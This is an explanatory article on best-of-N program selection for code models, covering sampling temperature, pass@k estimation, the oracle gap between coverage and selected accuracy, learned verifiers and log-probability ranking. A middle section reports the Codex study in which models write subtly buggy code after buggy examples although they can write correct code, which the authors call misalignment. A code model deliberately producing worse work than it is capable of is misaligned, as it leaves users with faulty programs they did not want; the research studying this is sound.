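# Choosing one program from many samples: likelihood scores, learned verifiers, and what happens when the number of samples grows

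## How programs are sampled, scored and judged

Best-of-N selection is a way to get a better program from a code model (a language model trained to write source code) without changing the model. A system asks the model for N programs for the same task, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. This can help because a code model rarely writes the same program twice, and its first attempt is often not its best. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, whose largest version solved 28.8 percent of a set of short Python tasks with one attempt each. With a hundred attempts per task, it wrote at least one correct program for about 70 percent of them, but a system that returns only one program still has to pick a correct one from the hundred.

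One of those Python tasks, for example, asks for a function `longest` that takes a list of strings and returns the longest one. If several strings tie, the function should return the first, and if the list is empty, it should return `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The description includes three examples: the empty list gives `None`, `['a', 'b', 'c']` gives `'a'`, and `['a', 'bb', 'ccc']` gives `'ccc'`.

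### From token probabilities to different programs

The model that writes the programs, here called the generator, works one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step the generator assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the task description and everything it has written so far. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole program is then a product, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, write as

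$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}).$$

A single sampled token can determine whether a program is correct. Suppose the generator is writing `longest` and has produced `return max(strings` so far. If the next token is a comma, the line will probably continue with `key=len`, which compares the strings by length. If the next token is a closing parenthesis, the function returns the string that comes last in alphabetical order, and the program is wrong.

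Temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. The generator first computes a raw number $z_v$, the logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. The sampling procedure divides the logits by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, so that token v comes up with probability

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w/T}},$$

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

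If the comma's logit is 1 higher than the parenthesis's and we ignore all other tokens, the model samples the comma 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 78 percent at 0.8, and more than 99 percent at 0.2. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most probable token, so every sample is the same program. Above zero, two runs on the same prompt diverge. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the difference can be as small as a renamed variable or as large as a different algorithm.

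A pool of N candidates sampled at temperature 0 would therefore be N copies of one program, leaving nothing to select. Raising the temperature too far makes correct answers less likely. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured four models' chances of solving individual questions from three benchmarks, including the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. Either the model solved the question at temperature 0 and did steadily worse as the temperature rose, or it failed at 0, improved up to a single peak, and then declined towards zero. Some easy questions followed the second pattern because the model's most probable answer was wrong, but a small amount of randomness was enough to avoid it.

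The best temperature also depends on the number of samples. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, counting a task as solved if any sample was correct (pass@k). Using the same measure, Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mixture of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10 percent at some sample sizes, but much of that advantage disappeared once they tuned the single temperature to the number of samples. Both results assume that a correct program is always chosen if the samples include one. A high temperature also produces more wrong programs that a real selector must reject, so the best temperature for that selector may well be lower.

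To add variety, He and colleagues also try beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial programs at every step, and reword the task in 18 ways that preserve its core meaning.

### Hidden tests and visible tests

The task `longest` comes from HumanEval, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues wrote to evaluate Codex. It has 164 problems, each with a function header, a description and, on average, 7.7 tests. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex's training data already contained solutions to many published ones. A program counts as correct if it passes every test when run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage. The benchmark uses tests instead of comparing a program's text with a reference solution because very different programs can compute the same thing. By a standard measure of textual overlap, wrong Codex programs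 often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

Chen and colleagues printed eight samples for `longest`, drawn from the largest Codex model at temperature 0.8. Three are correct, though all eight look like reasonable Python at a glance. Candidates 1 and 6 use `max` with `key=len` and handle the empty list separately, and candidate 5 does the same less directly. Candidate 2 sorts the strings by length and takes the last, which picks the wrong string in a tie. Candidate 4 sorts them alphabetically. Candidates 3, 7 and 8 crash on an empty list.

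Hidden tests, which the selector never sees, decide whether a program is correct. Visible tests are examples that come with the task, such as the three in the description of `longest`, and the selector may run them freely. They would be enough for this task, since each of the five wrong candidates fails at least one. Visible tests also helped on APPS, a larger and harder collection of programming problems with three examples each. On its introductory problems, a single Codex sample was correct 4.14 percent of the time. When Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples and kept only those that passed the three examples, a single surviving sample was correct 22.78 percent of the time. On competition problems, the same filter raised the rate from 0.02 percent to just 3.04 percent. In practice, He and colleagues object, visible tests rarely exist before somebody has written the function.

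Hidden tests can also be wrong or too few. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give the example of a HumanEval task that asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The program still passed because the elements happened to come out in order on the benchmark's own inputs. Liu and colleagues expanded the tests from an average of 9.6 per task, by their count, to 764.1. Measured pass@k fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on k, and some models changed places in the ranking. They also found errors in HumanEval's reference solutions. The problem persists in newer benchmarks. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, after an analysis found flaws in it. In this literature,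 "correct" means that a program passed the hidden tests, so the strength of the claim depends on the tests.

### Generator, score and hidden tests

With these pieces best-of-N selection has a short definition. For a task x, the generator writes candidates $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, a score s assigns a number to each, and the system returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \, s(x, y_i).$$

The hidden tests then check only $\hat{y}$. *CodeScaler* (2026) uses this procedure and scores the candidates with a reward model, a network trained to rate programs. Other scores come from the generator's own probabilities, from a second model that reads the code, or from running the candidates and comparing what they do. Generating N programs takes roughly N times the compute of generating one, and *CARET* (2026) notes that a model that scores the candidates adds another pass for each one.

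It helps to consider the generator, the score and the hidden tests separately, because each can fail while the others work. If none of the eight candidates for `longest` had been correct, no score could have selected a correct program. If the score had ranked candidate 2 above candidate 1, the selector would have chosen an incorrect program even though the generator had produced a correct one. If the hidden tests had been weak, candidate 2 could have passed them and been counted as correct.

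However, the failures may not be independent. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies tasks with a false premise, where the evidence available to the selector can favour programs that are built on that premise and fail the hidden tests, even when the pool contains a correct candidate. Suppose a model misread `longest` as asking for the last string in a tie, and the same model wrote the tests used for selection. Candidate 2 would then look better than the three correct candidates, and more tests from that model would strengthen the apparent case for it.

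### Accepting a program and ranking it

A verifier judges candidates without access to the hidden tests. It can be a trained model, a prompted model, or a set of tests. Some verifiers accept or reject each candidate, whereas a ranker only puts the candidates in order.

The difference matters when every program in the pool is wrong. A ranker still scores one of eight wrong programs highest, and best-of-N selection returns it with no sign of a problem. A verifier that can reject programs might reject all eight, and the system could then draw more samples or report failure. But accepting and rejecting is harder than ranking, because an acceptance threshold has to mean roughly the same thing on easy and hard tasks, whereas a ranker's scores need only be right relative to one another within a single task. Acceptance can also leave several programs to choose from. A perfect verifier would accept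 candidates 1, 5 and 6 without favouring any of them, though the choice hardly matters when all three are correct.

Tests can play either role. A system may require a candidate to pass all of them, or it may count passes and return the candidate with the most. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) counts passes. A model writes M tests for each of N candidates, and the system runs every candidate on all N × M tests. With eight candidates and five tests each, the winner might pass 31 of the 40 tests, which is a reason to prefer it but rather weak evidence that it is correct. *Route-Align-Verify for Functional Correctness in Code Generation* (2026) also ranks candidates, but it uses the visible tests that come with MBPP, another set of Python problems.

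A bare verdict also gives a programmer little to check. The ARBITER system in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) therefore supplies counterexamples and a diagnosis of each candidate along with its verdicts. A programmer can quickly test a claim such as "Candidate 8 crashes on an empty list", but has no such quick test for a score of 0.3.

### When a model can write better code than it returns

Alignment researchers are particularly interested in the gap between what a model can do and what it does. Chen and colleagues informally call a system misaligned if it is capable of a task people want it to do but does something else. A system that lacks the ability is merely incompetent. To make misalignment measurable, they proposed sufficient conditions: the model outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the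 user wants B. A model counts as capable if, for instance, a better prompt or a small amount of extra training brings the ability out.

A code model trained to predict the next token can meet these conditions because, in its training data, buggy code tends to precede more buggy code. After a bug, the most accurate prediction may therefore be another bug, even when the user wants correct code.

Chen and colleagues tested this in an appendix to the Codex paper. They wrote a subtly buggy solution for each of 30 HumanEval tasks. One task is to list the planets whose orbits lie between two named planets, and its buggy solution returns nothing if the caller names the outer planet first. The researchers then placed three solved examples before each new task, either all correct or all subtly buggy, chosen at random from the 30 but excluding the task itself. In a third condition, they gave no examples.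 They ran Codex models of several sizes on 158 tasks at temperature 0.2, and in some runs added an instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

Buggy examples led to worse programs than correct examples did, and the gap grew with model size. The instruction helped a little. Codex also wrote worse code with no examples than with correct ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) stresses that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy examples. The gap grew because they improved even more after correct examples.

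This could be misalignment, or the odd prompts may just have confused the model. Chen and colleagues thought confusion was unlikely to explain much, because their bugs were of a common sort and the training data contained plenty of poor code. That is plausible, but their assumption that Codex could easily learn to recognise the instruction to write correct code is less well supported, because they didn't train a model to check it.

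Later work supports the basic effect more clearly than the trend with model size. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), the share of correct single samples on HumanEval tasks fell from 41.1–54.9 percent to 0.5–3.1 percent when the half-finished function in the prompt contained a potential bug. This test is harder than the Codex one because the model has to work around the bug, and some of the drop may come from being unable to do so. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found that on bug-prone code, models were about as likely to write a buggy completion as a correct one, and 44.44 percent of their bugs exactly matched the historical bug. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) also found that models produced known bugs more often than the fixes, but the results differed little between the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2.

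Chen and colleagues suggested addressing the problem through training, by removing buggy code from the data, labelling code by quality, or training on human judgments of the output. Best-of-N selection tries to address it without retraining. If the generator gives good programs a reasonable probability, repeated sampling will produce some, and a score that tracks correctness better than the generator's sampling does can pick them out. *Model See, Model Do?* reports that the probability of the least likely token consistently favoured the fixed code, even though the models more often wrote the bug, which suggests that the generator contains information a selector could use. The Codex experiment measured unselected samples, so it doesn't show how much of that particular loss a selector would have recovered.

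Selection can only choose among the programs in the pool. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) notes that selection does not improve the generator's ability, and that the candidates it wrote limit how good the result can be. For example, a task printed next to `longest` in the Codex paper is to count the vowels in a word, counting "y" only at the end. Of the eight printed samples, some never count "y", some count it everywhere, and one always returns zero. None is correct, so no score could have selected a correct program. Drawing more samples might produce one, but it would also produce more wrong programs that an imperfect score could rank higher.

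## The gap between the best program sampled and the program selected

Oracle pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k candidates passes the hidden tests. A perfect selector would achieve this score, hence the name. Selected accuracy is the share of tasks on which a real selector returns a candidate that passes. The oracle gap is oracle pass@k minus selected accuracy, measured on the same candidate pools. Suppose a generator writes 20 programs for each of 100 tasks, 70 of the pools contain a correct program, and the selector returns a correct one on 50 tasks. The oracle gap is then 20 percentage points. No selector could have solved the other 30 tasks, because their pools contain no correct program.

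### Estimating oracle pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to draw ten programs per task and see whether any of them is correct. This gives only a yes or a no for each task, so the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 programs per task, counted the number c that passed the hidden tests, and worked out how often a random subset of k would include at least one of those. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible subsets, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only wrong programs. The estimate for one task is therefore

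$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and pass@k for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

If 10 of the 200 programs are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of k samples is correct is 5 percent for k = 1, about 41 percent for k = 10 and about 99.9 percent for k = 100.

The estimator is unbiased (right on average) because k programs picked at random from 200 independent samples are themselves k independent samples. If each is correct with probability p, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. A simpler method is to put the observed rate c/n into $1-(1-p)^k$, which in the example gives slightly lower values, 40.1 percent at k = 10 and 99.4 percent at k = 100. This is equivalent to drawing programs with replacement, so the same wrong program can come up twice. Chen and colleagues showed that this method consistently underestimates pass@k, and that the error doesn't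 quite vanish even when n is more than five times k. Because the error shrinks as n grows, a team that drew more samples per task would appear to have a better model.

Tasks differ in difficulty, so an average success rate can overstate the benefit of drawing more samples. On three HumanEval tasks printed in Chen and colleagues' paper, the largest Codex model has single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 36 percent. If every task had that average rate, ten samples would solve 99 percent of them. With the actual rates, the expected share is 63 percent with ten samples and 80 percent with a hundred, because about 61 percent of pools of a hundred samples contain no correct program for the hardest task, writing a function that decodes a scrambled string.

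Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, derive the general pattern. If the density of tasks with a small success probability p is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$, then for large k

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \propto k^{-\alpha}.$$

In earlier measurements, α is usually below 1. At α = 0.5, halving the share of unsolved tasks takes four times as many samples. This affects selection as well as compute, because the tasks that a generator first solves at large k tend to have one or two correct programs in a very large pool.

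### The share of headroom recovered

Selected accuracy is the chance that the pool contains a correct candidate multiplied by the chance that the selector returns a correct one when the pool contains one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call the first factor coverage, which is the same as oracle pass@k, and discuss the second as precision.

Codex-S is a version of Codex that Chen and colleagues trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval tasks with a single sample. With 100 samples per task, at least one was correct on 77.5 percent of tasks, but choosing the sample whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model solved 44.5 percent.

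Dividing 44.5 by 77.5 gives 57 percent for the second factor, which sounds respectable. But a selector that picked at random, and so scored 37.7 percent, would already reach 49 percent on this measure, because on easy tasks most of the candidates are correct anyway. A fairer measure counts only the improvement over a single sample, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{share of headroom recovered} = \frac{\text{selected accuracy} - \text{pass@1}}{\text{oracle pass@}k - \text{pass@1}}.$$

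Random selection scores 0, perfect selection scores 1, and a selector that does worse than random scores below 0. For Codex-S, the selector gains 6.8 of the 39.8 points between random and perfect selection, or about 17 percent.

That figure probably understates the selector's performance slightly. The paper is inconsistent about the temperature behind the 37.7 percent, since a caption gives 0.8 for all samples but the text gives 0 for the single-sample figure. Elsewhere it reports 32.2 percent for Codex-S, apparently at 0.8. Against that baseline, the share rises to 27 percent. The lower baseline is also more consistent with the paper's reported average benefit of 11.6 points over random ranking. A random candidate from the same pool is the right comparison for judging the score, whereas a user deciding whether to pay for 100 samples should compare with the best single attempt available.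 On either baseline, selecting by mean log-probability missed most of the possible gain.

### How the gap changes with the number of samples

With one candidate, the gap is zero because there is nothing to select. As k grows, oracle pass@k never falls, because adding a program doesn't remove a correct one, but selected accuracy can fall.

The eight printed candidates for `longest` show this. Candidates 1, 5 and 6 are correct. Suppose a score ranks the eight 2, 1, 6, 4, 5, followed by the rest. A wrong program then comes first, and the correct ones come second, third and fifth. If a system draws k of the eight at random and returns the one that ranks highest, its chances are as follows.

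| Programs drawn | Returned program is correct | At least one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| 4 | 44.3% | 92.9% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |

In a small draw, candidate 2 is often missing and a correct program wins. In the full pool it is always present and always wins. The calculation works for any fixed ranking of n candidates. The candidate at rank r is returned when the draw includes it and takes its other k − 1 programs from the n − r that rank lower, so the expected selected accuracy on a task is

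$$\sum_{r \,:\, \text{correct}} \frac{\binom{n-r}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The ranking in this example is made up. On a task where a correct program ranks first, the same formula gives a result that rises to 100 percent as the number of samples grows. A benchmark mixes both kinds of task, so its average can rise, level off or fall.

Brown and colleagues drew wide attention to how far the oracle figure can rise. They had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, make up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, where a model edits a repository to fix a real GitHub issue and the repository's tests check the result. The model solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent when an issue counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts succeeded. The best single-attempt system in 2024 solved 43 percent. In many of their experiments, the oracle figure followed the curve $\exp(ak^b)$,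 where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants, although some tasks departed from it visibly.

The 56 and 43 percent figures measure different things. The benchmark's own tests decided which of the 250 attempts counted, so 56 percent is an oracle figure, while the other system had to commit to one answer. The paper's cost comparison has the same weakness. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue covered 29.62 percent of the issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24.00 percent for $39. But a developer without tests for the fix would still have to choose among the five. Emadi (2026) finds this mistake repeatedly in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a critical review of research on scaling, and describes it as counting success before an answer is chosen. Users receive one answer, so they need to know how accurate that answer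 is.

Brown and colleagues tested three selectors on two sets of mathematics problems that had no automatic checker. One took a majority vote over final answers, one chose the answer that a reward model scored highest, and one took a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. On the harder set, MATH, coverage for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 82.9 percent at 100 samples to 98.44 percent at 10,000. Over that range, the selector that improved most went from 40.50 to 41.41 percent, so the gap between its accuracy and coverage widened from about 42 points to 57.

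The majority vote stalled because a rare correct answer doesn't change which answer is most common. This doesn't explain why the reward model also stalled, since it scores each answer separately. The team did not test the selectors on code, where a candidate can be run, so the stall is at best weak evidence about selecting programs.

### Two studies of fixed candidate pools

To measure the gap for code, a researcher can generate the pools once and apply different selectors to the same programs, so that any difference in the results comes from the selectors. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) did this in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* with the Qwen2.5-Coder family, drawing 50 candidates per task at temperature 0.8. They mainly wanted to know whether a small model with several attempts can replace a large one on a memory-limited device, but their pools can also be used to measure the gap.

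They used four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues introduced two of them, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which expand the tests in HumanEval and MBPP. LiveCodeBench supplied 175 competition-style problems, and BigCodeBench supplied 1,034 tasks that involve many different function calls. One selector ran the visible tests and returned the passing candidate with the highest mean log-probability. BigCodeBench has no visible tests, so the team showed the selector some of the benchmark's tests and hid the rest. The second selector, CodeT, ran tests the model had written and looked for groups of programs and tests that agreed. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, with shares of headroom calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

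| Benchmark | pass@1 | Selected, model-written tests | Selected, visible tests | Oracle pass@50 | Headroom recovered (model-written / visible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 69.6% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% | 45% / 51% |
| HumanEval+ | 82.6% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 15% / 82% |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 76.9% | 29% / 69% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.3% | n/a | 33.7% | 37.1% | n/a / 84% |

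The table leaves out CodeT on LiveCodeBench because Galanti and colleagues ran it there on different pools. Visible tests recovered at least half the headroom on every benchmark. Tests that the model wrote itself recovered less, and very little on HumanEval+.

Most of the gain from visible tests also came early. On MBPP+, the 7B model had achieved 83 percent of its eventual improvement after four attempts and 93 percent after eight.

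Galanti and colleagues then drew up to 500 candidates per task from the 7B model and examined why some tasks still failed. A task can fail because no candidate is correct. It can also fail because a correct and an incorrect program get identical results on the model-written tests. If the tests for `longest` never include a tie, candidates 1 and 2 pass and fail the same tests, so the results give no reason to prefer candidate 1. Finally, the results may differ between correct and incorrect programs, but the selection rule may still pick the wrong group.

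To separate these causes of failure, the team calculated how well an ideal selector could do using only which tests each candidate passed. The gap between CodeT and this ideal is due to the selection rule, the gap between the ideal and oracle pass@500 is due to the tests, and the remaining failures are due to the generator.

| Benchmark | CodeT correct | Lost by the selection rule | Lost by the tests | No correct candidate |
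|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7 | 6.5 | about 9 |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3 | 5.4 | about 6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7 | 8.9 | 57 |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0 | 18.6 | about 20 |

On LiveCodeBench, better selection could add at most 17 points, and more than half the tasks needed a better generator. On BigCodeBench, the tests were the larger problem. Replacing the 7B test writer with a 32B one on the same candidates changed CodeT's accuracy by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. The team did not report this comparison for BigCodeBench, where better tests could have helped most.

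The two tables allow a rough comparison of 50 candidates with 500. Oracle accuracy was roughly 1 to 6 points higher with 500 candidates on all four benchmarks, but there is no sign that the larger pools helped CodeT. It scored 77.5 percent on MBPP+ and 84.1 percent on HumanEval+ at both sizes, and 1.5 points lower on BigCodeBench at 500. That small drop may be noise, because the 500-candidate study used separate pools and its own sets of tasks.

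Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, looks at both the failures a selector repairs and the damage it can do. Hu drew five candidates per LiveCodeBench task from a newer and stronger generator, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with each of three random seeds, which gave 2,888 pools of five for the main comparison. The first candidate was correct in 72.33 percent of the pools, and at least one of the five was correct in 84.07 percent. The difference is 339 recoverable failures, pools where the first candidate was wrong but another was right.

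A selector gains by fixing recoverable failures and loses by replacing a correct first candidate with a wrong one. Hu writes the net gain as

$$\text{gain} = P(R \wedge D)\,q - P(C \wedge D)\,h.$$

R means that the failure is recoverable, C means that the first candidate is correct, and D means that the selector has usable evidence, such as tests that run. When it has that evidence, the selector fixes recoverable failures at rate q and replaces correct answers with wrong ones at rate h.

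| Selector | Fixed | Spoiled | Selected accuracy | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | 235 | 0 | 80.47% | 69% |
| Language model, same family | 199 | 98 | 75.83% | 30% |
| Model-written tests | 80 | 2 | 75.03% | 23% |
| Smaller model, different family | 175 | 118 | 74.31% | 17% |

The language model from the generator's own family fixed 59 percent of the recoverable failures, not far behind the visible tests. It also replaced 98 correct answers with wrong ones, which cancelled half of that gain, even though this happened in only 4.7 percent of the pools where the first candidate was right. There were about six such pools for every recoverable failure, so to break even a selector must be about six times as likely to fix a recoverable failure as to spoil a correct answer. Breaking even is harder with a better generator, because there are more correct answers to spoil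 and often fewer failures to fix. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where only 18 of 594 pools were recoverable, the same kind of selector fixed 5 failures and spoiled 15 correct answers.

Model-written tests rarely did harm, mostly because they rarely affected the selection. At least one candidate passed them in only 36 percent of pools, and otherwise the system returned the first candidate. Hu found that their verdicts on individual programs matched the official ones 53 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the visible tests. Hu had predicted that model-written tests would beat language models as selectors. They beat the smaller model, but the 0.8-point difference from the same-family model was within the margin of error.

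Hu treats the visible tests as a partial oracle because an audit of their overlap with the hidden tests covered only 50 of the 1,055 tasks. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it provides no evidence about what happens as N grows because every pool has five candidates. But Hu, like Galanti and colleagues, finds that visible tests recover much more of the headroom than tests a model writes for itself.

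### Weak tests and lucky passes

Every oracle figure depends on the hidden tests. A wrong program can pass weak tests, as ChatGPT's did on the HumanEval task about common elements, and a generator is more likely to write such a program when it has many attempts. Suppose a generator never solves some task, but 1 percent of its wrong programs pass the tests. The task counts as solved 1 percent of the time with one sample and 63 percent with a hundred.

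Galanti and colleagues' MBPP+ results show the size of the effect on a real benchmark. They used MBPP's original tests as the visible tests and the expanded tests to judge correctness. At least one of the 7B model's 50 candidates passed the original tests on 95.8 percent of tasks, but oracle pass@50 under the expanded tests was 87.3 percent, so the original tests would have inflated the oracle figure by 8.5 points. They would have inflated pass@1 by even more, from 69.6 to about 82 percent. The effect therefore need not grow with k when most tasks have a correct program in the pool.

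Weak tests distort the oracle gap more than they distort either of the scores it compares. If the original tests had also been the hidden tests, a selector that returned any program passing them would have matched the oracle, making the gap zero. With the expanded tests, the gap was 8.7 points. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of good selection when the selector and the evaluation use the same tests.

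Lucky test runs can also raise coverage. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite tasks had flaky tests, which can give different results when run twice on the same program. On two issues, some candidates returned the elements of a Python set without ordering them, and passed only when the order happened to match. A lucky pass becomes much more likely with 250 attempts. The overall results were similar once the team removed the flaky tasks, so flaky tests don't explain the rise to 56 percent.

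CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, also has the opposite fault. Some of its problems allow several correct outputs while the tests accept only one, and some test inputs break the problem's own rules. Thirty-five of the 122 problems with Python reference solutions had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. When a problem allows several correct outputs, repeated sampling is partly a search for a program that happens to print the one the tests accept. A selector without the hidden tests has no basis for preferring that program to an equally correct one that prints a different output, so this part of the oracle gap does not reflect the selector's quality.

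Lucky guesses are a bigger worry in mathematics, where only the final answer is checked. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that led a Llama 3 model to correct answers on grade-school problems, and judged more than 90 percent of them sound. Even on problems the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, 11 of 15 chains were sound, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. The paper doesn't report a comparable hand check for programs.

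Oracle figures can also be too low for reasons unrelated to programming ability. When Galanti and colleagues ran a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, on LiveCodeBench, only about a quarter of its outputs contained the marked code block that the evaluation expected, and outputs without one never passed. On 93 of the 175 tasks, none of the 50 attempts contained the block, so those tasks counted as unsolved even if the model had written a working program.

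## Ranking by the generator's own probability

The cheapest score for best-of-N selection is the probability that the generator gave each program as it wrote it. The system has already computed the token probabilities, so ranking the candidates needs no second model and no tests. Adding up the logarithms gives the summed log-probability,

$$\text{sum}(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}),$$

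which is the logarithm of the probability of the whole program y, given the task x. Mean log-probability divides this sum by the number of tokens n. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to minus the mean. As Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, point out, choosing the lowest perplexity is the same as choosing the highest mean log-probability.

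### How length changes the ranking

The sum and the mean can rank the same programs in opposite orders. Take three candidates of different lengths:

| Program | Tokens | Summed log-probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −4.0 | −0.20 |
| B | 60 | −6.0 | −0.10 |
| C | 200 | −11.8 | −0.059 |

The sum ranks A highest, and the mean ranks C highest. Every extra token lowers the sum unless its probability is exactly 1, so the sum tends to be higher for short programs. A version of `longest` that omits the check for an empty list is one line shorter and scores higher, but it crashes on an empty list.

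The mean removes this penalty but can reward repetition. Once a model has written the same line several times, it often gives the next repetition a probability close to 1. Program C starts with 20 tokens averaging −0.5, then repeats one line for 180 tokens averaging −0.01. Each repetition pulls the program's mean towards −0.01, however low the first 20 tokens scored.

Any particular program like C is rare, and at temperature 1 the generator is about 2,400 times as likely to write A. But a program can be repetitive in many ways, and one such program in the pool is enough for a selector that maximizes the mean to choose it. If 2 percent of samples are degenerate in this way, about 10 percent of pools of five and 87 percent of pools of a hundred contain at least one.

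### Why a probable program might be correct

Ranking by probability can catch bugs that arise because the generator happened to sample an unlikely token. For example, if it usually continues `return max(strings` with a comma but draws a closing parenthesis instead, the resulting program is wrong and also less probable than similar programs in the pool.

Ranking programs by the generator's own probability is much less useful when the wrong program is a common way to write code. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows two solutions that CodeLlama wrote for the same task. The correct one compares every pair of elements in a list, while the wrong one compares only adjacent elements. The tokens in the two programs had similar average probabilities. A loop over adjacent elements is ordinary Python and right for many other tasks, so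 a model that predicts text would not assign it a low probability.

A generator can also split its probability among several correct programs. Suppose it writes six versions of a correct program with a probability of 10 percent each, one wrong program with a probability of 15 percent, and various rarer wrong programs the rest of the time. If the programs are about the same length, ranking by either the sum or the mean selects that most common wrong program whenever the pool contains it. A single random sample is correct 60 percent of the time, but 80 percent of pools of ten samples contain that wrong program, so accuracy after selection falls to about 20 percent.

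Sampling already favours probable programs, and choosing the one with the highest summed log-probability strengthens that preference. As N grows, the selected program approaches the most probable program for the task, which greedy decoding also searches for, imperfectly but with little compute. Increasing N therefore can't keep improving selection unless the most probable program is usually correct.

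### Results on Python benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared the two scores in 2021, using the 12-billion-parameter Codex model on HumanEval at temperature 0.8. Choosing by mean log-probability beat choosing at random, but choosing by the sum could do slightly worse. The mean also beat back-translation, which scores a program by how well a second model can recover the task description from it.

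Most of the gain from ranking by probability seems to have come well before the pool reached 100 samples. For Codex-S, ranking beat random choice by an average of 11.6 points across pools of 1 to 100 samples, and by only slightly more at 100 samples, where it was 12.3 points above the lower of the two reported baselines. Since a pool of one gives no gain, the curve must have risen quickly and then either flattened or peaked and fallen slightly. The average gain for the original Codex model was more than 2 points smaller. Its oracle accuracy, by contrast, kept rising, from 46.8 percent with 10 samples to 72.3 percent with 100.

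Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, tested mean log-probability against a simple measure of consensus that doesn't involve running any code. Their basic score is the average number of distinct tokens a candidate shares with each other candidate. A stronger version gives more weight to tokens with high probability and multiplies the result by the candidate's own average token probability.

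With pools of 25 samples from a later Codex model, random choice was correct on 43.5 percent of HumanEval tasks. Mean log-probability and the basic consensus score both reached 53.9 percent, and the stronger consensus score reached 56.8 percent. Across five generators and three benchmarks, mean log-probability beat random choice in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the stronger consensus score beat mean log-probability in all 15.

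Part of the consensus score's advantage probably comes from not dividing by the size of the program, which favours programs with many different tokens over short or repetitive ones. When Jain and colleagues normalized a probability-weighted version of the score, its accuracy on HumanEval fell from 55.8 to 46.2 percent. Variety alone was not enough, though, since choosing the most varied program reached only 51.0 percent on HumanEval and did slightly worse than random choice on MBPP.

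On MBPP, as the number of samples grew from 5 to 100, accuracy under mean log-probability fell steeply and soon dropped below random choice, while accuracy under the consensus scores held steady. Jain and colleagues think that ranking by the mean selected degenerate text. Program C shows how that could happen, but they don't report how many of the selected programs were degenerate. Their MBPP figures are also inconsistent, giving both 51.2 and 41.6 percent for what appears to be the same test of mean log-probability. Both are below the random baseline of about 53 percent, so the finding that mean log-probability does worse than random choice is more reliable than the size of the gap.

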